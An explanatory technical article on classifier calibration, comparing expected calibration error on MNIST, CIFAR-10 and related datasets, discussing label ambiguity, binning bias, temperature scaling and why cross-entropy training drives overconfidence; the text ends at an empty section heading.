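# Why image classifiers make more confident errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and how far label ambiguity explains it

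## Confidence, calibration and ambiguous labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, layered functions with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on thousands of labelled pictures until the network's answers match the labels. The network outputs a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that users commonly read as the probability that the answer is right.

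How safely a classifier's confidence can be read as its chance of being correct depends on the network and the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, confidence follows accuracy closely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, confidence is often too high, and the standard measure of the mismatch differs sharply between the two datasets. A common explanation is that people disagree about what some of the photographs show, yet each has a single label. A rival explanation is that the network makes more errors on new photographs than on the ones it trained on.

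### The two datasets

MNIST holds 70,000 grey-level images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges (*THE MNIST DATABASE*) built it from two collections held by NIST, the US standards institute, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so the researchers mixed the two collections. They also made sure that nobody's handwriting appeared in both the training and test sets. They scaled every digit to fit the same box and centred it, which leaves a classifier little to deal with except the shape of the stroke. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) later traced the digits to their writers and found that 48 Census Bureau employees wrote almost half of the test set.

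*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) explains that each MNIST label is the digit a form told the writer to copy. The label therefore records what the writer was supposed to write, regardless of how a reader would read the handwriting.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 32×32-pixel colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and the test set has exactly 1,000 images of each. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the classes as non-overlapping. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Objects appear at many angles and against many backgrounds, and some are half hidden.

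The CIFAR-10 images came from internet searches for the class names, and human labellers then removed those that did not match the name searched for. A labeller looking at a small brown animal therefore already had the word "cat" in mind, and decided only whether to keep the picture, not which of the ten classes fitted it best. A doubtful cat was either removed or labelled "cat" like any other, so the published label does not record the doubt. MNIST labels do not record doubt either, because every digit has exactly one label.

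### From raw outputs to a confidence

The last layer of a ten-class network produces ten raw outputs, also known as logits, one for each class. They can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If $z_k$ is the raw output for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

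The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a network's raw outputs for a photograph are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 54.6 for cat, 7.4 for dog and 1 for each of the others, which add up to about 70. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.78 for cat, 0.11 for dog and a little over 0.01 for each of the others. The network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.78.

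The confidences depend only on the differences between raw outputs, so adding 5 to all ten changes nothing. Doubling all ten raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.78 to 0.98 but leaves the ranking of the classes the same. This arithmetic doesn't make a confidence of 0.78 correspond to a 78% chance of being right, so any such agreement comes from training. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, so the loss on an image approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

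### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

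$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, a program that answers "cat" with confidence 0.1 for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set is perfectly calibrated because it is right on 1,000 of the 10,000 images.

Few predictions on a finite test set share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins of equal width between 0 and 1 and compute the accuracy and average confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a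 handful of images.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$. The tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses the same formula. Ten invented predictions in two bins are enough to work it through:

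| | Confidence up to 0.5 | Confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 |
| Average confidence | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Correct predictions | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Weight | 4/10 | 6/10 |

The lower bin contributes 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 and the upper bin 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.14, so the ECE is 0.18. Confidence and accuracy therefore differ by 18 percentage points on average, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin.

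The choice of bins affects the ECE. If all ten predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.70, the accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE is only 0.10, because underconfidence in the lower bin now cancels part of the overconfidence in the upper one. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition of ECE did not specify how to form the bins or how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues handle multiple classes by considering only the confidence in the predicted class. ECE values from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated with the same binning and the same treatment of multiple classes.

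ECE also doesn't depend on which predictions in a bin were wrong. It would be 0.18 whether the two errors in the upper bin were the predictions at 0.75 and 0.85 or the ones at 0.97 and 0.98. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this as a general weakness, because the formula uses averages and one extremely wrong prediction may barely change the result.

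The Brier score does register such a prediction. It compares the whole set of predicted probabilities with the label, image by image, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2.$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The photograph to which the network gives 0.78 for cat and 0.11 for dog scores about 0.06 if the label is cat and about 1.41 if the label is dog.

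The target can also be a distribution. If 60% of annotators call that photograph a cat and 40% a dog, $y$ can be 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the score becomes 0.12. These shares are the photograph's human label distribution.

However, a low Brier score requires a classifier to distinguish between images as well as be calibrated. The program that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.1, and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.9, because it gives every image the same prediction. The Brier score is therefore a good measure of overall prediction quality but a poor way to isolate miscalibration.

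### Overconfidence and confident errors

A group of predictions is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. The ten predictions in the table are overconfident because their average confidence is 0.70 and their accuracy is 0.60. A single prediction cannot be overconfident in this sense, because it is either right or wrong, and any confidence below 1 allows for both outcomes. A confident error is a single wrong prediction with confidence above some conventional threshold, such as 0.9.

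Calibrated classifiers make confident errors too. A calibrated classifier that is 95% confident on each of 1,000 images will get about 50 of them wrong. A classifier with the same confidence but 90% accuracy would get about 100 wrong, and only the extra 50 would be a sign of overconfidence.

Counting confident errors is a bad way to rank classifiers by calibration. A calibrated classifier that is 95% confident on each of 1,000 images gets about 50 wrong. One that is 99% confident on each and gets 20 wrong is slightly overconfident, but it makes fewer than half as many confident errors. These counts are also a bad way to compare calibration across datasets. Photographs are harder to classify than digits, so a network will get more of them wrong, and some of those errors would be confident even if the network were perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence increases the number of confident errors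 further.

Because overconfidence belongs to the group, a single correction to the whole group can reduce it. Temperature scaling divides all the raw outputs of a trained network by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the classes does not change. With $T = 2$, the photograph in the earlier example is still classified as a "cat", but with confidence 0.41 instead of 0.78.

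### Ambiguous, mislabelled or just hard

When a classifier's answer differs from the label, the picture may be ambiguous, the label may be wrong, or the network may have failed on a clear picture with a correct label. All three lower accuracy equally, so someone, preferably several people, has to look at the picture to tell them apart.

A label is ambiguous when the image supports more than one class, so that careful people disagree about it. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find possibly mislabeled test images and showed each one to five online workers, who could choose the recorded label, the algorithm's alternative, both or neither. One MNIST digit was labeled 4, the algorithm suggested 9, and no answer won a majority.

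The best prediction for an ambiguous image splits its confidence between the plausible labels. Suppose 60% of digits with a certain shape are labeled 4 and 40% are labeled 9. A classifier whose confidence matched those proportions would predict 4 with confidence 0.6 and be wrong 40% of the time. It would be calibrated, and no classifier could do better. Ambiguity alone therefore makes some errors unavoidable but doesn't cause overconfidence. A network becomes overconfident only if its confidence also stays high on images where it should drop.

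A label error is a plainly wrong label on a clear image. For example, the CIFAR-10 test set contains a frog labeled "cat", though most of the workers who saw it agreed that it was a frog. If a network classifies this image as a frog with confidence 0.99, the benchmark counts the correct prediction as a confident error. The label should be corrected, because changing the network to match it would make the network worse.

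The remaining cause of error is difficulty, where the image is clear and the label is correct but the network has not learned to recognise that kind of picture. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit, showing the runway and part of the nose. Their algorithm flagged the label as suspicious, but human reviewers judged it correct. LeCun et al. (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, made the same distinction for MNIST. Some of the digits their network misread were "genuinely ambiguous", while others were easy for people to read but written in styles that were rare in the training set. They expected more training data to help. With more data, a network can learn to read an unusual 7, but for a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 it can at best learn the correct probability of each label.

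In practice the categories overlap. Northcutt and colleagues count an image as a label error whenever fewer than three of the five workers confirm the recorded class, so their totals include both the disputed 4 and the obvious frog. The disputed digit is also hard to categorize because a form asked somebody to write a 4. The writer may have made a careless 4 or copied the wrong digit, and nobody can tell which from the image.

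## Benchmark measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and similar datasets

In *Trust, or Don't Predict*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained standard convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training converged. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0036 on MNIST and about 0.067 on CIFAR-10, roughly nineteen times as high.

They also measured selective accuracy, the accuracy on only those predictions whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions that reach it. Selective accuracy matters to anyone who plans to act on confident predictions and send the rest to a person.

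| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0036 | about 0.067 |
| Selective accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Selective accuracy, threshold 0.99 | about 0.995 | above 0.90 |

The results at the 0.99 threshold are the clearest sign of overconfidence. If a network is calibrated, at most 1% of its predictions with confidence 0.99 or more are wrong. About 0.5% were wrong on MNIST and up to 10% on CIFAR-10, which is up to ten times the limit for a calibrated network. Hard photographs alone cannot explain this, because a calibrated network would give fewer answers with 0.99 confidence on hard photographs, and at least 99% of those answers would still be right.

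Shahnazari and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 results to "high levels of label uncertainty" and also mention varied images and noise, but they measured none of these. They did not ask people to relabel the photographs or check whether the confident errors fell on ambiguous ones, so their explanation is untested.

### A score for confident errors

The main purpose of their study was to propose a score called confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA), which rewards confident correct answers and penalizes confident errors. The calculation first drops every prediction with confidence below a threshold $\tau$. Each remaining prediction, with confidence $c$, gets the weight

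$$\phi(c) = \frac{c-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

which is 0 at the threshold and 1 at full confidence. The score is the average of these weights, with a plus sign for correct answers and a minus sign for errors:

$$\text{CWSA}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|S_\tau|}\sum_{i \in S_\tau} \phi(c_i)\, s_i.$$

Here $S_\tau$ is the set of remaining predictions, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if prediction $i$ is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, a prediction at confidence 0.9 adds 0.8 to the sum if it is correct and subtracts 0.8 if it is wrong. An error at 0.55 subtracts only 0.1. A variant, CWSA+, counts errors as zero.

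At threshold 0.5, CWSA was 0.939 on MNIST and 0.445 on CIFAR-10, while CWSA+ was 0.953 and 0.60. The difference between the two scores is the penalty for errors, 0.014 on MNIST and 0.155 on CIFAR-10. Both this penalty and the error rate among predictions that met the threshold (0.02 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10) were about eleven times as large on CIFAR-10. Taken at face value, these figures imply that errors had about the same average confidence on both datasets, roughly 0.85, and that CIFAR-10 had more confident errors mainly because it had more errors.

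However, CWSA does not measure calibration. Suppose a prediction has a 60% chance of being right. Its average contribution to the score is $\phi(c) \times (0.6 - 0.4)$, which grows with the confidence $c$, so the network scores best by giving that prediction a confidence of 1. The same is true of any prediction that is more likely to be right than wrong. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, because its expected value is best when the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

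### Dividing ECE by the error rate

The CIFAR-10 network made about eleven times as many errors, so some of the nineteenfold difference in ECE may simply go with the difference in error rate. Dividing ECE by the error rate gives a rough idea of how much. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. In that case

$$\frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{error rate}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{average confidence}}{\text{error rate}}.$$

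The numerator on the right, 1 minus the average confidence, is the error rate that the network's confidences imply. The ratio is therefore the share of errors that the confidences don't account for. It is 0 for a calibrated network and 1 for a network that gives every answer 100% confidence. It cannot be higher than 1 because overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate.

Selective accuracy at threshold 0.5 implies error rates of about 0.02 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. The ratios are then

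$$\frac{0.0036}{0.02} \approx 0.18 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.067}{0.22} \approx 0.30.$$

The nineteenfold difference in ECE is the product of an elevenfold difference in error rate and a 1.7-fold difference in the ratio of ECE to error rate. Most of the difference in ECE corresponds to the larger number of errors on CIFAR-10. The rest is a real difference in calibration relative to error, since the error rate implied by the confidences was about 30% too low on CIFAR-10 and about 18% too low on MNIST.

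This calculation is rough. The 0.5 threshold leaves out the least confident predictions, which are often wrong, so the full error rate on CIFAR-10 is probably above 0.22 and the ratio below 0.30. Rounding matters more on MNIST, where an accuracy of 0.98 could have been rounded from anything between 0.975 and 0.985, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.24.

The calculation also doesn't show that errors cause overconfidence, since a network that is wrong on 22% of photographs can still be calibrated.

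### Low ECE with many confident errors

Shahnazari and colleagues also tested their score on artificial classifiers, one of which shows that a model with a low ECE can still make confident errors. They simulated an "overconfident" model on 1,000 cases with three possible classes, drawing its confidence at random between 0.9 and 1 whether its answer was right or wrong. The model was right in 94.3% of cases, and all 57 of its errors had confidence of at least 0.9. Its ECE was only 0.0069, about a tenth of the real CIFAR-10 network's.

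The ECE is low because the average confidence, about 0.95, is close to the accuracy. A calibrated model with the same confidences would make about 50 errors, and this one made 57, so despite its name it is only slightly overconfident. Its main problem is that its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. At the 90% accuracy specified in the simulation's design, the same confidences would have produced an ECE of about 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the general problem that a uniformly confident classifier can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

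Wide bins also hide part of the miscalibration. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the top bin. Predictions near 0.9 are about 4 points underconfident and predictions near 1 are about 6 points overconfident, so the gaps mostly cancel. With very narrow bins and unlimited data, the ECE would be about 0.025. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives a more extreme example, with 450 wrong answers at confidence 0.52 and 550 correct ones at 0.58. They all fall in the same bin, so the ECE is 0.003.

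The "calibrated" model in the simulation is far less calibrated than the "overconfident" model, but its confidence is far more useful for finding errors. By design, its correct answers have confidence between 0.8 and 1 and its errors have confidence between 0.5 and 0.7, so a user could remove every error by ignoring answers below 0.75. Its ECE is still about 0.13, because answers in the higher range are right more often than their confidence implies, and answers in the lower range are right less often.

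The study contains several inconsistencies:

- Shahnazari and colleagues call the overconfident model's ECE of 0.0069 "high", although it is about a twentieth of the calibrated model's.
- For the overconfident model at threshold 0.99, they give a CWSA of 0.221 in the text and 0.0431 in a table. The table's values at high thresholds fit their formula only after multiplication by coverage.
- They write that CWSA+ is higher than selective accuracy at every threshold on CIFAR-10, but at 0.5 it is 0.60 against 0.78. It can never be higher, because no weight exceeds 1.
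- They present CWSA as a way to detect overconfidence, but it ranks the overconfident model above the calibrated one at six of the seven thresholds in their tables.

None of this directly affects the ECE and selective accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is a reason to treat those numbers as approximate. If the real-data CWSA values also include a factor for coverage, the estimated average confidence of errors, 0.85, is too high, and errors on the two datasets may not have been equally confident.

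### House numbers, objects and finer classes

The pattern had already appeared in 2017, when Guo and colleagues measured ECE for some of the best networks then available. They did not test MNIST, but they did test Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of digits cropped from photographs of houses. SVHN has the same ten classes as MNIST and the same 32×32 colour format as CIFAR-10. They also tested CIFAR-100, which has the same format but 100 classes.

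The table lists some of their results before recalibration and adds the ratio of ECE to error. A ResNet is a deep network with shortcuts between layers, and stochastic depth skips some layers at random during training. LeNet-5 is a much smaller network from the 1990s.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-152, stochastic depth | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.22 |
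| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 5.64% | 4.12% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |

The low ECE on SVHN shows that colour photographs do not necessarily make a network overconfident. Guo and colleagues point to SVHN's low error rate and say its ratio of ECE to error is comparable to that of other datasets. This holds for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, where their two networks have ratios of 0.25 and 0.28, but not for CIFAR-10, where the four larger networks range from 0.55 to 0.74.

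From the stochastic-depth network on SVHN to the one on CIFAR-10, the error rate rises by a factor of 2.8 and the ECE by a factor of 9.4. On a multiplicative scale, the higher error rate therefore accounts for a little less than half of the contrast, compared with about four fifths between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two networks differed slightly, and the SVHN network was trained on 598,388 images and the CIFAR-10 network on 45,000.

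By contrast, the ratio of expected calibration error (ECE) to error rate falls from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The plain ResNet-110 makes 4.5 times as many errors on CIFAR-100 but has only 3.6 times the ECE. A network can therefore have a much higher ECE on a harder dataset without being worse calibrated relative to its errors.

Of the five networks, LeNet-5 makes the most errors on CIFAR-10 and has the lowest ECE. All five were tested on the same photographs with the same labels, so the ambiguity of those photographs cannot by itself explain why the ratio varies almost fourfold, from 0.19 to 0.74. The networks' design and training also matter. Ambiguity could still contribute if it affects larger networks differently, for example if they fit ambiguous training labels more completely.

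Temperature scaling supports this. It cut the same ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.83% and the ratio from 0.74 to 0.13 without changing the photographs, the labels or the errors.

These networks are nearly a decade old, and some newer models are underconfident, so the numbers are not a guide to current systems. Recent studies still find similar contrasts between datasets, though. *h-calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 4.75% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84% for a stochastic-depth ResNet-152 on SVHN. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) tests ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in MNIST's format. With one combination method, ensembles of convolutional networks had an ECE of 12.8% on CIFAR-10 and 5.1% on Fashion-MNIST. For Bayesian neural networks,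 which treat their weights as uncertain, the figures were 5.2% and 1.7%.

### How binning distorts ECE

*h-calibration* reports an ECE for SVHN almost twice the value that Guo and colleagues found with the same design. Separate training runs may explain the difference, but ECE values this small are also hard to measure.

Even a perfectly calibrated network usually has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds $n$ predictions that each have a probability $p$ of being right. By chance, the accuracy in that bin will differ from $p$ by an average of about

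$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

ECE ignores whether a bin's accuracy is above or below its confidence, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. For example, a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated digit classifier might have 9,700 of its 10,000 test predictions in the top bin, where 99.5% are right, and 50 in each of six lower bins, where about 60% are right. Its error rate would be 1.7% and its expected ECE about 0.002, all due to chance. That is more than half of the 0.0036 that Shahnazari and colleagues measured on MNIST.

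Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias with simulations in which they knew the true calibration error. They fitted a distribution to the confidences of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, then generated right and wrong answers so that the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. Across a million samples of 200 predictions each, estimates using the usual 15 equal-width bins were systematically far above the true error of zero. The bias shrank as the true error grew. With 5,000 predictions, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points.

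They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so their numbers do not carry over exactly to ordinary ECE, but the problem is general. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also finds that estimated ECE falls with more data, and that the bias is worse for better calibrated models. In *V-ECE* (2026), Berta, Braun and colleagues tested estimators on two-class problems with a known calibration error. Most of the estimators that, like ECE, used the same data to estimate the accuracy curve and to measure the gap gave values that were too high in 69% to 98% of trials.

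ECE can also be too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that using more bins on ImageNet reveals calibration error that fewer bins miss. The same test on CIFAR-10 was inconclusive. The network was right on 93.1% of images, which left little calibration error to detect, and the test set was smaller than ImageNet's.

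These distortions matter for comparisons between datasets because accurate networks give most answers a confidence close to 1. With equal-width bins, most of their predictions therefore fall in the top bin and very few in the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that the distribution of confidences depended more on the dataset than on the network design. It was most skewed on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was highest, and least skewed on ImageNet, where accuracy was lowest. Two networks with equal true calibration error can therefore have different measured ECEs because one has an easier task.

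On MNIST, the choice of calibration measure largely determines which network looks best calibrated. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* ranked ten networks of the same design for each dataset, using many calibration measures, and tested how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among measures with equal-width bins, the average correlation was 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.16 on MNIST. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), which compared methods for estimating a model's uncertainty about its own probabilities, found MNIST too easy, with almost no error for some of the models.

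The miscalibration on CIFAR-10 is too large to be caused by binning. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) applied a statistical test without bins to a convolutional network's 10,000 CIFAR-10 test predictions and rejected perfect calibration with a p-value below 0.0001. Chance deviations inflate the ECE proportionally more on MNIST, where the true value is close to zero. Correcting for them would probably lower the MNIST ratio below 0.18 and raise the contrast with CIFAR-10 somewhat above 1.7-fold.

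There are better measures than standard ECE. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, which were consistently less biased in their simulations. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares recalibration methods by how much they improve the Brier score or similar scores, because ECE is too sensitive to design choices. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reports accuracy, Brier score and log loss in the main text for one ResNet-101 design trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and puts ECE in an appendix. The Brier score and log loss work well for comparing methods on one dataset but are harder to interpret across datasets, since a harder task worsens the Brier score even when calibration is perfect.

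### Why comparing datasets cannot identify the cause

The main problem with these comparisons, whichever measure is used, is that the datasets differ in several ways. CIFAR-10 images are more complex than MNIST images, and the error rate is about eleven times as high. The labelling process also differs, and the share of images that people disagree about may differ with it. Any of these differences could raise ECE, and comparing only two datasets cannot separate their effects.

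Dividing by the error rate does not separate the causes either, because ambiguity itself makes some errors unavoidable. Part of the elevenfold difference in error rate may therefore come from ambiguity, and dividing would wrongly attribute that part to general difficulty. The error rate is also tied to the rival explanation, because when a network gets nearly all its training images right, its test error nearly equals its generalization gap, the difference between its error rates on test and training images. A high test error could then reflect ambiguous photographs, too few training examples, or both.

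SVHN's images are colour photographs like those of CIFAR-10, but it has about thirteen times as many training images. One would expect its low ECE if digits are less ambiguous than animals, but also if more training data narrows the generalization gap. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes the amount of training data while keeping the kind of image and label the same, or one that changes the ambiguity of the labels while holding the generalization gap steady.

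## Theory: two routes to overconfidence

A network is overconfident when its confidence on new images exceeds its accuracy on them. Ordinary training pushes networks toward this even when the dataset has no ambiguous images. Ambiguous images are a second route to overconfidence, because a network can be almost certain of an answer that many people would reject. Whether a benchmark detects this depends on where its test labels come from.

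### How much overconfidence an error rate allows

Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate. To see why, take only the bins in which average confidence is higher than accuracy, and call this set $O$. Confidence is never above 1, so in each of these bins confidence minus accuracy is at most 1 minus accuracy. Weighting the bins by size and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{m \in O} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{m \in O} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{error rate}.$$

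The left side is the overconfident part of ECE. The middle term is the number of errors in the overconfident bins divided by the total number of predictions, so it cannot exceed the overall error rate.

A digit classifier that is right on 99% of its test images can therefore be overconfident by at most 0.01 on average. Even if it gave every prediction a confidence of 1, its ECE would be 0.01, less than a sixth of the 0.067 that Shahnazari and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. So a low ECE on MNIST is weak evidence that a training method produces sensible confidences.

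Underconfidence has no such limit. The same classifier would have an ECE of 0.39 if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.6.

The error rate is only an upper limit on overconfidence, which a network reaches by giving full confidence to every answer, right or wrong. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 reached between 19% and 74% of that limit. The limit explains why networks can't be very overconfident on MNIST, but not why large networks come as close to it as they do on CIFAR-10.

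### Why confidence keeps rising after the network fits its labels

The derivative of the usual training loss, known as cross-entropy, with respect to the raw output $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\bigl(-\log p_y\bigr) = p_k - y_k,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the recorded label, and $y_k$ is 1 for that label and 0 for every other class. Training moves the raw outputs against this derivative. It raises the output for the recorded label in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability.

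Once the recorded label has the highest probability, the network's accuracy on that image cannot improve. But $1 - p_y$ stays above zero for any finite raw outputs, so training continues to widen the gap between the recorded label and the rest, though the gradient shrinks as confidence rises.

When the network gets every training image right, it can lower the loss on all of them by scaling up its raw outputs. For the photograph with raw outputs of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes, the loss is 0.25 if the label is cat, and doubling the outputs cuts it to 0.02. If a test photograph with the same outputs is labelled dog, doubling them raises the loss from 2.2 to 4.0. The training loss doesn't include any such increase, because the network no longer misclassifies any training image.

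For linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how this plays out. They assumed that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss then has no minimum at any finite weights. If gradient descent, the standard training procedure, runs for $t$ steps, the weights approach

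$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \text{a much smaller remainder},$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The direction settles down while the length keeps growing. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but if the final direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to $\log t$.

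The proof covers deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer. But Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization, that is, without any of the usual methods for restraining the weights:

| Passes through the training set | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
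| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer validation errors over time, but its loss per error (validation loss divided by validation error) rose from about 4 after 50 passes to 13 after 4,000. A loss of 13 on an image means the network gave the recorded label a probability of about two in a million. Soudry and colleagues write that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, only that its weights are growing. That is true of its accuracy, but the model does get worse for anyone who relies on its confidence.

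Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the training data and compared the test images it got right with those it got wrong. After pass 150, when they first cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the average test loss rose, as Guo and colleagues had also seen, and ECE rose with it. The whole increase in loss came from the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network's probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, so it was growing more confident in its wrong answers too.

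Stopping training early only partly fixes overconfidence. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the intermediate network with the lowest ECE on validation images, its test ECE improved but its test error was significantly higher.

None of this depends on ambiguity. It needs only a network that fits its training images and gets some new ones wrong, as an identity makes clear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{conf}_{\text{test}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}} = {} & (\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}) \\
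& - (\text{conf}_{\text{train}} - \text{conf}_{\text{test}}) \\
& + (\text{conf}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{train}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term on the right is the generalization gap. The last term is close to zero for a network that has near-perfect accuracy and near-total confidence on its training images. Such a network avoids overconfidence on test images only if its average confidence drops by as much as its accuracy does from training to test images. Experiments that vary the generalization gap can check directly whether this happens.

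### Overconfidence without excess parameters

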